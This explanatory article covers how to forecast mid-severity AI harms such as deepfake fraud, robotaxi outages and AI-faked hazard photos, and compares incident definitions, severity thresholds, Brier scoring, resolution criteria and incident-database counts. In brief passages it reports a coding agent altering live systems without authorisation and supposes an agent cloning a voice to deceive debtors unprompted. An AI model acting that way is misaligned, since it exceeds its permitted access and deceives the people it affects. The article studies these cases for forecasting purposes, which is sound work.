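# Forecasting AI harms below the level of catastrophe: fraud, infrastructure failures and information disruption

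## What is a mid-severity AI harm, and what does it mean to forecast one?

Forecasting AI harms below the level of catastrophe means making numerical predictions about the damage AI may do in the coming months and years, which can later be checked against events. These harms kill people, cause financial losses or undermine public order, but do not threaten humanity as a whole. They include large-scale fraud, infrastructure failures, disruptive cyberattacks and the mass spread of false information. Forecasters use databases of AI incidents, crime-loss statistics, prediction markets and expert surveys. The field is young, and forecasters do not yet agree on what to count.

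In July 2024 a fraudster contacted a Ferrari executive over WhatsApp and then by phone, using a clone of chief executive Benedetto Vigna's voice to press for an urgent, secret deal. The call ended when the executive asked which book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier (Fortune, 2024).

On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped at the same time in Wuhan. Some stopped on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were trapped for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). The police attributed the stoppage to a system failure, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

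In December 2025, after a small earthquake in northwest England, a picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster spread on social media. The bridge was undamaged, and the picture probably came from an AI tool. Network Rail, which runs the track, stopped trains for about an hour and a half to inspect it, affecting 32 services, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025).

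None of these events was a disaster, and the Ferrari fraudster got nothing. Anyone forecasting how many such events will happen next year must first decide which of these count.

### Incidents and hazards

The most widely used definitions come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, describe an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. They admit four kinds of harm:

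- injury or damage to people's health, including mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment, where "property" takes in financial loss.

An AI hazard is an event of the same kind that "could plausibly lead to" an incident but has not. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) keeps both definitions.

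The AI Incident Database, a public collection maintained by human editors, defines incidents differently. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as "an alleged harm or near harm event" that affects people, property or the environment and in which an AI system is implicated. A near harm is a chain of events that could readily have ended in harm if something outside the system had not stopped it, as when a bank employee steps in just before the victim of a voice-cloning scam transfers money. The database has no "hazard" category. Its nearest equivalent is the "issue", a harm that has not yet occurred or has not yet been detected.

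The two definitions classify the Ferrari call differently. The AI Incident Database lists it as an incident, *Incident 966*. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards, so the call was a hazard under the OECD's definition. But the OECD also runs an automatic monitor that uses language models to sort news stories into incidents and hazards, and its entry, *Ferrari Executive Thwarts Deepfake Scam Attempt* (2024), labels the call an incident because the fake voice facilitated "attempted harm". One could defend that label by pointing to the executive's distress or to Vigna's reputation, since the OECD's definition covers psychological and reputational harm. However, the entry's stated reason is the attempt itself, which the definition does not cover.

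The OECD's monitor also includes an event that Atherton and McGregor would leave out. On 19 July 2026, ChatGPT went down in several countries, and users filed just over 250 complaints. The monitor's entry, *Global ChatGPT Outage Disrupts Service Worldwide* (2026), classes the outage as an incident that disrupted critical infrastructure. Under Atherton and McGregor's guide, even thousands of reports that a chatbot is unavailable do not make an incident unless someone documents a more serious consequence.

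Two forecasters who both predict "500 AI incidents next year" may be predicting different things, so each has to name the incident list that will be used to resolve the forecast. Definitions show no sign of converging. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) still listed the boundary between incident and near miss as unsettled.

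Another judgement is attribution, or how far AI caused the harm. Atherton and McGregor apply a "but-for" test, asking whether this particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. The Lancaster picture passes because the trains would have run without it. However, the rail minister, Lord Hendy, said in a written answer that Network Rail had treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report (Parallel Parliament, *Railways*, 2025). The case for attributing the harm to AI is therefore weaker, since a convincing hoax made with older tools might also have stopped the trains.

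Other cases are harder to classify. According to the OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), Amazon's cloud business suffered a 13-hour disruption in December 2025 after its coding agent Kiro, a program that writes and changes software on its own, altered live systems without authorisation. Amazon blamed user error. In November 2026 a run of outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and others. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a possible indirect link, in which AI tools uncover software flaws, companies rush out patches, and the patches cause new faults. Nobody has shown that this happened in any of the November outages. If someone did, the OECD's word "indirectly" could be stretched to cover it. The definitions give some support both to counting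 all these outages as AI harms and to counting none, so two forecasters could reach very different totals.

### A ladder of severity

Definitions of this kind determine whether something counts, but not how large the harm is. Perset and Aranda do grade incidents by severity. A "serious" AI incident involves a death or comparable harm, and an "AI disaster" disrupts a community so badly that the community may be unable to cope. They don't attach sums of money to either grade, and they leave each jurisdiction to judge seriousness for itself. Sidhu and colleagues found no standard classification of AI incidents, and there is no standard range for "mid-severity" harm either.

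Numerical thresholds come instead from the people who write forecasting questions. The lowest one commonly used is on Manifold, a prediction market where participants bet play money and the price of a bet serves as a probability. One Manifold question, *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*, is about the harm that an AI system will cause within three days, and its bottom bracket ends at 100 deaths or $100 million. Another, *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, has a threshold of $1 billion or 100 deaths. Metaculus, a platform that pools the probabilities of many volunteer forecasters, has used that same threshold and a higher one of $200 billion or 1,000 deaths. An early version of New York's RAISE Act, a law on AI safety, had a similar threshold of $1 billion or 100 people killed or seriously injured.

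Expert surveys have used higher thresholds. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting contests. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the panel's May and June 2026 wave, in which the organisers asked about an event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and separately about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. For MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts rated harms on a five-step scale from negligible to catastrophic. The top step meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage.

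| Threshold | Where it is in use | Dollars per death |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million or 100 deaths | Manifold (Carlini questions) | $1 million |
| $1 billion or 100 deaths | Metaculus; Manifold (*Will AI cause an incident*) | $10 million |
| $100 billion or 50 deaths | Expert panel (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*) | $2 billion |
| $200 billion or 1,000 deaths | Metaculus | $200 million |
| $100 billion or one million deaths | MIT | $100,000 |
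| More than a tenth of humanity | Expert panel (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*) | none |

The last column divides the money threshold by the number of deaths and shows that the rungs do not form one scale. A train crash with 60 deaths and modest damage would meet the expert panel's threshold for major harm but neither of Metaculus's. A software failure that cost $5 billion and killed nobody would meet Metaculus's lower threshold but fall far short of the panel's. Losses of $100 billion count as a "major harm event" in one survey and a "catastrophe" in the other. Probabilities for different rungs should therefore be compared with care.

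A workable definition of a mid-severity harm is an event that causes losses of roughly tens of millions of dollars to about $100 billion, kills between a few people and some thousands, or visibly disrupts public services or public information. At the lower limit, single events start to stand out from ordinary thefts and breakdowns; smaller losses matter mostly in total. The upper limit is close to the MIT researchers' threshold for catastrophe, at least in money, and is about where comparable past events, in any technology, become too rare to estimate frequencies from. The definition includes disruption because a financial minimum alone would probably exclude Wuhan and Lancaster, where the damage was mostly stopped traffic.

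This band partly overlaps with what *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) calls "existing" risks, meaning risks that have already produced observed harm, as opposed to existential ones. Near its top, the band also includes events that other technologies and ordinary accidents have caused but that AI may not have caused yet. Forecasts of these events are the most useful and the hardest to make.

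### Three kinds of target

A forecast of serious AI harm can be at least three different kinds of number. It can be the probability that some event happens at all, as in the Metaculus question on whether an AI malfunction will cause 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage before 2032. It can be a count, such as the number of new incidents that the AI Incident Database will record in 2027. Or it can be a yearly total, such as the losses from cyber-enabled crime that victims report to the FBI, which the expert panel's organisers asked for. Those losses were $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025, but they cover all such crime, whether or not AI played a part.

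A hypothetical example shows why the choice matters. Suppose that ten million people each have a 10% chance of losing $1,000 to a scam next year, and that a large cloud provider has a 10% chance of a single failure costing $10 billion. The scams would be expected to produce a million thefts and a loss of $1 billion. The expected loss from the cloud failure is also $1 billion, but the two risks are otherwise different.

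If the thefts are independent of one another, their number will almost certainly fall within two or three thousand of a million, so their yearly total is predictable to within a fraction of a percent. The cloud failure's total will be zero in nine years out of ten and $10 billion in the other, so it will never be near its average. The two do the same damage on average, but if the question is whether any single event will cause at least $1 billion in damage, the cloud failure has a 10% chance of producing a yes and the thefts have none. Counting incidents has the opposite problem, because the cloud failure adds at most one to a count that includes about a million thefts.

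Real thefts are not independent, because one better voice-cloning tool raises everybody's risk at once. If the true chance of being robbed could be anywhere from 8% to 12%, the total could be anywhere from $800 million to $1.2 billion, which is still a much narrower range than the cloud failure's. A yearly total is therefore the natural thing to forecast for fraud. For rare large failures, it is the probability of an event above some size, or a probability distribution over sizes. The Carlini question takes the second form, with brackets from under 100 deaths to over 100,000.

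Incidents are also hard to count, because someone must decide where one event stops and another starts. Most people would count the more than a hundred taxis that froze in Wuhan as one incident, because they stopped together and police cited a single system failure. Atherton and McGregor advise against splitting a campaign into separate records just to raise the count, but they allow a campaign and one of its parts to each have a record when both are useful. Sidhu and colleagues say it is still an open question how many incidents to count when a single model does a little harm to many people through many separate products.

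Some harms build up over months or years instead of occurring as single events. Li and colleagues, who studied 499 incidents involving generative AI, point out that such harms rarely appear in the databases they used, which define an incident as a single event. They give the gradual devaluation of human creative work as an example. Even an accurate forecast of the number of incidents would miss this kind of harm.

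### How forecasters work and keep score

Most forecasts of this kind start from a base rate, which is how often such events have happened per year or per unit of use. The reference class is the set of past cases used to calculate that rate. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a record of major urban transport stoppages contains four events in 20 years, or 0.2 a year. If such events occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in the coming year is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. Over five years it is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%.

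If we narrow the reference class to fleets of driverless taxis, and suppose there have been two stoppages in four years, the rate becomes 0.5 a year and the chance of at least one next year is 39%. Neither estimate is simply correct, because the narrow class resembles the case more closely but rests on only two events. A single lucky or unlucky year would have changed its rate a good deal. The fleets are also growing, so a rate per mile driven might work better than a rate per year. Forecasters call miles driven, or any similar measure of the opportunity for harm, the exposure.

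A question also needs resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding which answer was right. Small differences in these rules can change the answer. Metaculus's question about $1 billion in damage requires an AI *malfunction*. Its Manifold counterpart requires that the incident follow directly from the AI's decisions, actions or output, and it counts each death as $10 million in damage, so 60 deaths and $400 million in other damage would be enough for a yes. The Carlini question requires that the AI be the primary cause. If a single fraud took $1 billion using flawless cloned voices, the voice software would have worked as its makers intended, so Metaculus would have grounds to resolve the question as no. Manifold might resolve it as yes, since the cloned voice is the AI's output.

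Forecasters can be scored once their questions have resolved, most commonly with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions. Lower is better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.2² = 0.04 if the event does not happen and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Because the difference is squared, if an event's true probability is *p*, a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating exactly *p* rather than a more confident or more cautious number.

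A forecaster is well calibrated if about a fifth of the events to which they give 20% happen, about half of those to which they give 50%, and so on. A forecaster can be well calibrated without being very informative. If 20 of 100 questions resolve yes, someone who says 20% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.16. Suppose a second forecaster gives 50% to 30 of the questions, 15 of which resolve yes, and 7% to the other 70, five of which resolve yes. The second forecaster is just as well calibrated but has a better Brier score, 0.12, because their forecasts separate the more likely events from the less likely ones.

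The score is much less informative for rare events. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) concerned an attack before 2025 in which large language models, the technology behind chatbots, played an important part. The community forecast was 0.4% and the question resolved as no, giving a score of 0.000016. A forecast of 4%, ten times higher, would have scored 0.0016, and both scores look superb. If events each have a true chance of 1%, a forecaster who says 1% every time will average 0.0099, and one who says 0% every time will average 0.0100. It would take about 1,600 independent questions to distinguish that gap from luck using the score alone.

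## How is a vague worry turned into a question that can be settled?

Nobody could give the claim "AI will cause a fraud wave" a Brier score, because it doesn't define a wave. If reported fraud losses rise by 20% next year, some people will call that a wave and others an ordinary bad year. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2024) observed that people with confident opinions about AI often phrase them this vaguely. They'll say that AI can never reason, but avoid claims that events could disprove, such as that AI will never beat a human at Go.

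A question that can be settled needs an event, a threshold, a link to AI, a time window, a source that decides the answer, and a rule for what happens if that source changes or stops publishing. The link to AI and the source cause most of the problems with AI questions, but a careless choice of any other element can also ruin a question.

### The parts of a question

People have to be able to agree afterwards on whether the event happened. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend checking whether a clairvoyant, shown the question, could say definitively if the event had happened, a test from Philip Tetlock, a political scientist who studies forecasting. "Fraud wave" fails this test because even someone who knew about every fraud of 2027 would not know how many make a wave. The guidelines give the example of whether an AI will show a goal that its makers did not supply,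 which is hard to settle because it is unclear what would count as such a goal.

A question's threshold is meant to exclude events too small to matter, but it can fail if harm adds up in a way the question's author did not foresee. *Best practices for question writing* lists "trivial pathways" among the common faults of technical forecasting questions, and *[Carlini questions] Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* may contain one. Its lowest bracket ends at 100 deaths within three days, and all deaths for which self-driving cars are at fault count towards the total. A worldwide fleet that killed just over 12,000 people a year would average 100 every three days. That is about a hundredth of today's road deaths, so the answer could rise above the lowest bracket even if AI had made driving far safer.

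A harm has at least two dates that a time window could refer to, the day it happened and the day someone reported it. Manifold's *Will AI impersonation on social media cause a minimum of $50M+* requires companies to disclose the losses during 2026. A theft in 2025 that a company disclosed in 2026 could count, but a theft in December 2026 probably would not, because the accounts come out the next year. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* requires both the incident and its public documentation to fall in 2026. Carlini's three-day limit instead restricts how long the damage may take to build up, so it excludes a computer worm that does its damage over a month.

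Metaculus' guidelines recommend resolving questions with figures that a reliable body publishes regularly. They also warn that the platform normally rejects questions that would take its staff more than about 15 minutes to resolve. That is enough time to look up a number in a report, but not to find out whether a hacker used a language model. So the answer to a question about AI harm usually depends only indirectly on the harm itself, through what somebody has published about it.

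Sources also disappear. Several thousand people submitted forecasts to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a platform run by the American research organisation RAND, but the programme has ended and its site is now a read-only archive. Metaculus administrators try to replace a defunct or inadequate source with an equivalent, unless the question's text rules that out. If nobody can establish what happened, they resolve the question as "ambiguous". If the facts are clear but one of the question's assumptions has failed, perhaps because the source changed its method, they annul it. Forecasters get no score in either case. However, if the criteria require a particular body to confirm the event and that body never comments, the question resolves as "no".

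Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, offer a template that forces an author to make some of these choices. They call it SORT, for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe, and every question takes the form "Among S that O, how many R per T?" One of their examples concerns investment scams:

- subject: US residents
- opportunity: exposure to online investment scams that involve AI-generated video, images or voices
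- risk event: losing money
- timeframe: a calendar year

The subjects can be things other than people. Mengesha and colleagues counted conversations when they studied chatbots and self-harm, and crashes per million miles when they studied self-driving cars. A single harm can be turned into several valid questions, and the template requires the author to choose between them openly.

The most useful part of SORT is the opportunity, because ordinary forecasting questions tend to leave it out. It requires the author to name the exposure, which an analyst needs to tell a more dangerous technology from a more widely used one. It can also reveal that the exposure is unknown, as it is for most fraud, since scammers do not report their failed attempts. However, SORT does not include a minimum size, a deciding source or a fall-back. Mengesha and colleagues designed it to monitor harms over time, so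 a forecaster who borrows it has to add those parts.

They also suggest testing whether a question is too narrow by running it against a database of past incidents. A question about teenagers who died by suicide with a chatbot's help would have few full matches and many partial ones, such as adults who died or teenagers who survived. A high ratio of partial to full matches suggests that the question is too specific. It also means that a forecaster has few past cases from which to take a base rate.

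### A question about state cyberattacks

A longer example shows how these choices interact. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) opened on 19 December 2025 and concerned critical infrastructure in the G20, a group of large economies. It would resolve as yes only if three conditions all held before 1 July 2026:

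1. The attackers used AI in a substantial way.
2. A recognised body attributed the attack to a state or to a group with state ties.
3. The attack measurably disrupted critical infrastructure in one of the 19 countries that belong to the G20.

The threshold for disruption was low, either a two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million. Mid-severity harm begins far higher, at tens of millions of dollars. Infrastructure included hospitals, food systems and government networks as well as power and water, so a two-hour outage of a hospital's records system would probably have qualified.

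Some serious events would still not have met the criteria. They excluded Spain and Poland, which are not G20 members in their own right. They also excluded disruption caused solely by defensive measures, so if a pipeline company had shut its pumps to keep intruders out, the resulting fuel shortage might not have counted. Pure espionage did not count either. A month before the question opened, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out roughly 80–90% of a spying campaign. A repeat of that campaign would not have met the disruption requirement, despite the state backing and substantial use of AI.

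The AI condition was fairly loose. AI-written phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords, counted as a qualifying use. Credible reporting that explicitly called the attack "AI-enabled", "AI-powered" or something similar was enough to meet the condition. The question could therefore wrongly resolve as yes if a reporter gave an ordinary attack a fashionable label.

Attribution to a state was much more demanding. It had to come from a G20 government, a major cybersecurity firm, the security division of a major technology company, or an authoritative body such as a national cybersecurity agency. It had to be a formal assessment made with reasonable confidence, but it did not have to be definitive. If the attributing body named a hacking group that already appeared on established lists with suspected state ties, nobody had to confirm the state's role again. Attacks by criminals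 or activists without such ties did not count, however much AI they used.

By the end, 67 forecasters had made 327 forecasts, and the crowd forecast was 4%. The question resolved as no on 1 July 2026, the day it closed.

That does not show that no such attack took place. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 30% chance of a state using AI to disrupt G20 infrastructure for two hours in those six months. If it did, there was a 40% chance that a recognised body would attribute the attack to the state before the deadline, and then a 30% chance that the published account would mention AI. The probability of a yes is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 3.6%. Someone who thought the attack itself fairly likely could therefore have given almost the same answer as the crowd.

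In this example, a "no" is also weak evidence that no attack took place. An attack happens but the question resolves as no in 30 − 3.6 = 26.4% of cases, and the question resolves as no in 96.4% of cases overall. After a "no", the forecaster should still put the chance of an attack at 26.4 / 96.4, or about 27%, down from 30%.

Such silence has ordinary reasons. A utility may restore service and publish nothing about the cause. A government may know who was responsible but keep quiet to protect its intelligence sources. Investigators may identify the attackers but be unable to tell what software they used on their own computers, because a phishing email written by a chatbot can look just like one written by a competent person. The investigation may also finish in August, too late for a July deadline.

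Gil (2021), in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, describes a contract on the betting exchange Tradesports about whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the contract resolved as no because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which told the exchange it would not provide it for national security reasons. Gil calls a question like this "misaligned" rather than ambiguous, because the rules were clear but did not match what people wanted to know.

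One remedy is to let a trusted person or panel decide. Metaculus does this for some important questions, through "resolution councils". A council can follow the spirit of a question when the wording fails, but forecasters then have to predict the council's judgement, which Gil considers a drawback. A council also could not have learned of an attack that everyone involved kept secret.

Splitting RAND's question in two would probably help more. Forecasters could first estimate the chance of a state-attributed attack that disrupts G20 infrastructure, and then the chance that a recognised body will report the use of AI if such an attack occurs. Metaculus has a format for this, the conditional pair. Readers could then see whether a low forecast reflected doubt about the disruption or only about the report of AI use. A later resolution date, with the attack still confined to the original six months,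 would give investigators time to publish.

### Four rules for blaming AI

To compare RAND's rule with other ways of linking a harm to AI, suppose a gang clones the voice of a company's finance director from a recorded speech. A gang member uses the clone to phone an accounts clerk, who transfers enough money to meet any question's threshold. The police then announce that the gang used a deepfake.

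One rule is the but-for test, which attributes a harm to AI if it would not have happened without AI. *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* uses a version of this test. If the clerk paid because the cloned voice sounded right, the harm probably meets the but-for test on its own. This is uncertain because fraudsters have long used emails or a confident manner to talk people into payments, and nobody can check whether the clerk would have paid without the cloned voice.

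Under the fine print of that Manifold question, however, the answer is most likely no, because the gang planned and ran the fraud, even though AI produced the voice. The author excludes AI that people use merely as a tool, as they might use Photoshop, but counts campaigns that humans start and AI largely leads. Anything in between is to be resolved as "N/A". The author also excludes simple narrow-purpose models such as speech recognition, and a voice cloner is arguably one of those.

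Carlini's question is stricter and requires AI to be the primary cause. The suggested test is who is legally or morally at fault, which for the phone call is clearly the gang. In one example, a bridge designed by an AI system collapses. The collapse counts if no human reviewed the design. If an engineer worked with an AI system known to be fallible, then reviewed the design and signed it off, the engineer is at fault.

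The answer then depends heavily on how much people delegate to AI. A firm could keep every future collapse from being attributed to the AI by having one tired engineer sign 200 designs a day. Some respondents in Carlini (2025) seem to have reasoned about delegation too. Many who expected little damage argued that nobody would connect AI directly to large critical infrastructure within about six years. They may be right, but we would still know little about how much harm AI will do as an adviser or as a criminal's tool.

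Manifold's $100 million question for 2026 requires loss of control, meaning that the AI system acts in ways its developers did not intend, evades human oversight or "behaves autonomously in harmful ways". The criteria exclude misuse by humans. The cloned voice did what its users wanted, so it does not count.

Traders on Manifold put the chance of such an incident at 25% in May 2026, but it is hard to know what they were betting on, because parts of the question's AI-written description conflict. The description counts harmful autonomous behaviour as loss of control, but it also says the question resolves to no if the system was "operating as designed (even if harmful)". Both clauses would apply to an autonomous trading program that followed its design and lost $200 million of other people's money. The question also names the AI Incident Database as a source that could settle it. But the database's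 editors, Atherton and McGregor, state that it records publicly documented allegations and does not adjudicate every factual claim, so an entry there would not establish that a loss of control had occurred.

RAND's rule requires a credible source to describe the event as AI-enabled. The phone call meets this rule as soon as a newspaper repeats the police announcement, though the fraud would fail RAND's other conditions. The rule is by far the easiest to apply, but it doesn't measure how much difference AI made. The call would meet it even if the voice clone was poor and the clerk was working with the gang.

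Two variations on the case show further differences between the rules. In the first, the gang gives an AI agent the company's name and tells it to get money. The agent then chooses the clerk, clones the voice and makes the call. In the second, a business tells its own agent to collect unpaid invoices, and the agent clones a voice to do so, even though nobody told it to deceive anyone.

| Rule | Gang uses a voice cloner | Gang hands the job to an agent | Agent does it without instructions to deceive |
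|---|---|---|---|
| Would not have happened without AI | Probably yes; probably no if "mere tools" are excluded | Probably yes | Yes |
| AI is the primary cause | No | Probably no | Probably yes |
| Loss of control | No | No | Yes |
| Credibly described as AI-enabled | Yes, once reported | Yes, once reported | Yes, once reported |

The looser the rule for counting an attack as "AI-enabled", the more the count depends on how common AI has become. For a question about data breaches at large financial firms, Mengesha and colleagues counted any use of AI in support of an attack, and assumed that nearly all sophisticated attacks on the sector now involve some. On that assumption, the question is effectively about sophisticated attacks in general, because the "AI-enabled" condition excludes almost none of them.

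Each rule also needs a standard of proof. Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026* uses "preponderance of the evidence", the legal term for more likely than not. Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* concerns an AI system that scams someone out of at least $500 without explicit instructions to do so. It requires evidence of the system's apparent intent, such as logs of its reasoning or an unambiguous pattern of behaviour. A victim would rarely have those logs, so a yes may depend on the developer or operator releasing them.

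The standard for settling a question can be too strict to be useful. Commenting on Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025*, which counts misuse as well as malfunction, one trader objected to the phrase "directly and unambiguously". The trader predicted that nothing would ever meet that standard and that the result "will say more about the resolver than the question".

For fraud, credible description is fairly clearly the best rule, preferably with a short list of whose descriptions count, such as courts, police forces and regulators. "Primary cause" and "loss of control" exclude nearly every case in which a criminal uses AI, and those cases are most of what people worry about. A but-for rule is closer to the worry, but it requires somebody to judge what each victim would have done without the AI.

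### Three ways to ask about a fraud wave

The worry about a fraud wave can now be turned into three different questions. A binary version might read: "Will a court, police force or financial regulator report by 30 June 2028 that any organisation lost at least $50 million in 2027 to a single fraud that used a cloned voice or face?" The extra six months allow for slow reporting. If official accounts disagree about the sum, the lowest figure is used. If no official body has reported such a case by the deadline, the answer is no.

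This question would miss a wave of small thefts, however large their total. It could also resolve as yes because one gang got lucky in an otherwise quiet year.

Adding up losses across victims helps only for the victims the criteria cover. The $50 million impersonation question on Manifold adds up losses only for companies in the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US firms, and only from impersonation on six named social media platforms. Neither WhatsApp nor the telephone is on the list of platforms, so the Ferrari call would have been excluded even if the fraudster had succeeded and Ferrari had been American. The question's title refers to "US corporate losses", which is much broader. To catch this kind of mismatch, Metaculus has question writers check before publishing whether the headline makes a stronger or weaker claim than the criteria.

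A count question works best when one body publishes the number on a regular schedule. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How many global victims of data-leaking ransomware will there be* (2025) is a good model, although it is not about AI. Ransomware is used to lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment. The question named *Data Breaches Digest* as the deciding source and explained where in its report to find the figure for August 2025, so nobody had to argue about what the question meant. It also gave the figures for the three previous Augusts (198, 398 and 449). The final crowd forecast gave 82% to the range from 450 to 549, which proved correct. The result is less impressive because forecasting closed on 1 September, when August was already over.

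For fraud, the source could be the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which publishes a report each April on the previous year's complaints. Its report on 2025 was the first with a section on AI. According to Mengesha and colleagues, about 4,400 of that year's investment-fraud complaints referred to AI. The count question would be "How many investment-fraud complaints that refer to AI will the centre report for 2027?" The answer ranges should be wide because there is only one earlier value. The criteria should also void the question if the centre drops the figure or changes how it identifies these complaints.

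This version misses victims who do not complain and those who never learn that the voice or video was fake. The count can also rise without any extra fraud, because after a year of news stories about deepfakes, more victims will suspect AI and mention it in their complaints.

The loss question uses the same source: "What total losses will the centre report for those complaints?" For 2025 the figure was $632 million, out of $8.65 billion for all investment fraud. A dollar total rightly gives more weight to large thefts, but it can hide a sharp rise in small ones. If 10,000 more people each lost $1,000 and complained, the number of complaints would more than triple, while losses would rise by less than 2%.

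The loss figure also includes money that victims would have lost to an ordinary scammer, so a rise would not show that AI had caused it. A forecaster could avoid having to identify AI by asking about all investment fraud, but then a boom in cryptocurrency prices might draw in enough new victims to produce the wave, even if scammers were using no more AI than before.

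## What do AI incident databases record, and can their counts be forecast?

A forecaster of fraud complaints can use the FBI's yearly figures. The nearest equivalents for AI harms in general are counts from incident databases, which people usually cite when they say that AI incidents are rising.

Counts differ widely between AI incident databases. The AI Incident Database (AIID) recorded 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*. The OECD's monitor recorded 435 for January 2026 alone and averaged 326 a month over six months. Both projects draw mainly on news reports, but they turn those reports into entries so differently that a forecast of one count is a poor guide to the other.

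### From news story to entry

Anyone can submit a report to AIID, usually a news article. Human editors check it against the database's definition of an incident and decide whether it describes a new one or belongs with one already on file. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, credited 96 named submitters when the database held just over 750 incidents. By the end of July 2026, the incident numbering had reached 1618. Stanford HAI considers these hand-checked records better than automatic ones, but slower to appear and skewed towards English-language media and highly visible events.

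Merging reports into incidents takes judgement, and the resulting counts may not reflect an operation's size. Early in 2026, scammers used AI-generated pictures of two missing Florida dogs, Hazel and Archer, to ask the dogs' owners for vet's fees. The May to July list in *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) gives each dog's case its own incident number. An investment-scam network that ran across 15,500 web domains also has one number, so it adds one incident to the yearly count, while the dog scams add two.

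Paeth and colleagues discuss a harder case, in which the Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal brought down the government. AIID records the scandal as a single incident, although each family arguably suffered its own. The incident's start and end dates are also unclear, which matters for yearly counts. For repeated failures of the same system, the editors have proposed a lighter record called a "variant", which they would attach to an existing incident.

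According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, its automatic monitor works in these steps:

1. A commercial service, Event Registry, processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". About 1,000 events a day concern AI.
2. A small language model discards events that seem unrelated to harm, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
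3. The models classify the individual articles too. If most of an event's articles get a different label, the event takes that label.
4. Another model writes a title and summary from three leading articles and adds details such as the type of harm and its severity.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

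The software adds articles to an event for four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event, so a lawsuit that returns to the news every few months could produce several entries.

Near-duplicate entries also get through within days of each other. In early December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* had two hazard entries, one day apart, about warnings from the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, on Russia's use of AI for disinformation. Several more entries were about fears that AI would break encryption. One of these covered a $10 million fund that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance had set up to guard against that threat, so the total included a measure to prevent harm.

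That total was about 19,672 incidents and hazards, up from about 16,358 in mid-July according to OECD figures, an average increase of roughly 23 a day. AIID added 148 incidents from May to July, fewer than two a day.

A third project, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, uses a language model to label the incidents in AIID's reports by cause, type of risk and severity. The tracker covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* All of them come from AIID, so a rise in the tracker's numbers does not independently confirm a rise in AIID's.

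### How severe are the incidents?

Editors of the AI Incident Database and their partners once tried to grade incidents by hand but could not keep up. When Paeth and colleagues wrote, the most widely applied scheme for describing harm covered 214 of the roughly 750 incidents. An older set of grades in the database counts harm as "severe" if a small number of people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed", so a fatal crash and a near miss could receive the same grade.

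The MIT tracker uses a language model to rate the severity of harms. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the tool worked at its launch. The model first summarised the reports and listed the harms. It then rated their severity in a separate step, using only that list, because the commentary in news reports had distorted its ratings. It gave a score in each of ten categories, such as physical harm, financial loss and privacy. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* now has 13 categories, and its scale runs from 1 ("negligible") to 5 ("catastrophic").

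In Mylius's spot checks, about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. That is a large error on a five-point scale, but humans also disagree with one another. For MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents in ten categories each. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa:

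κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

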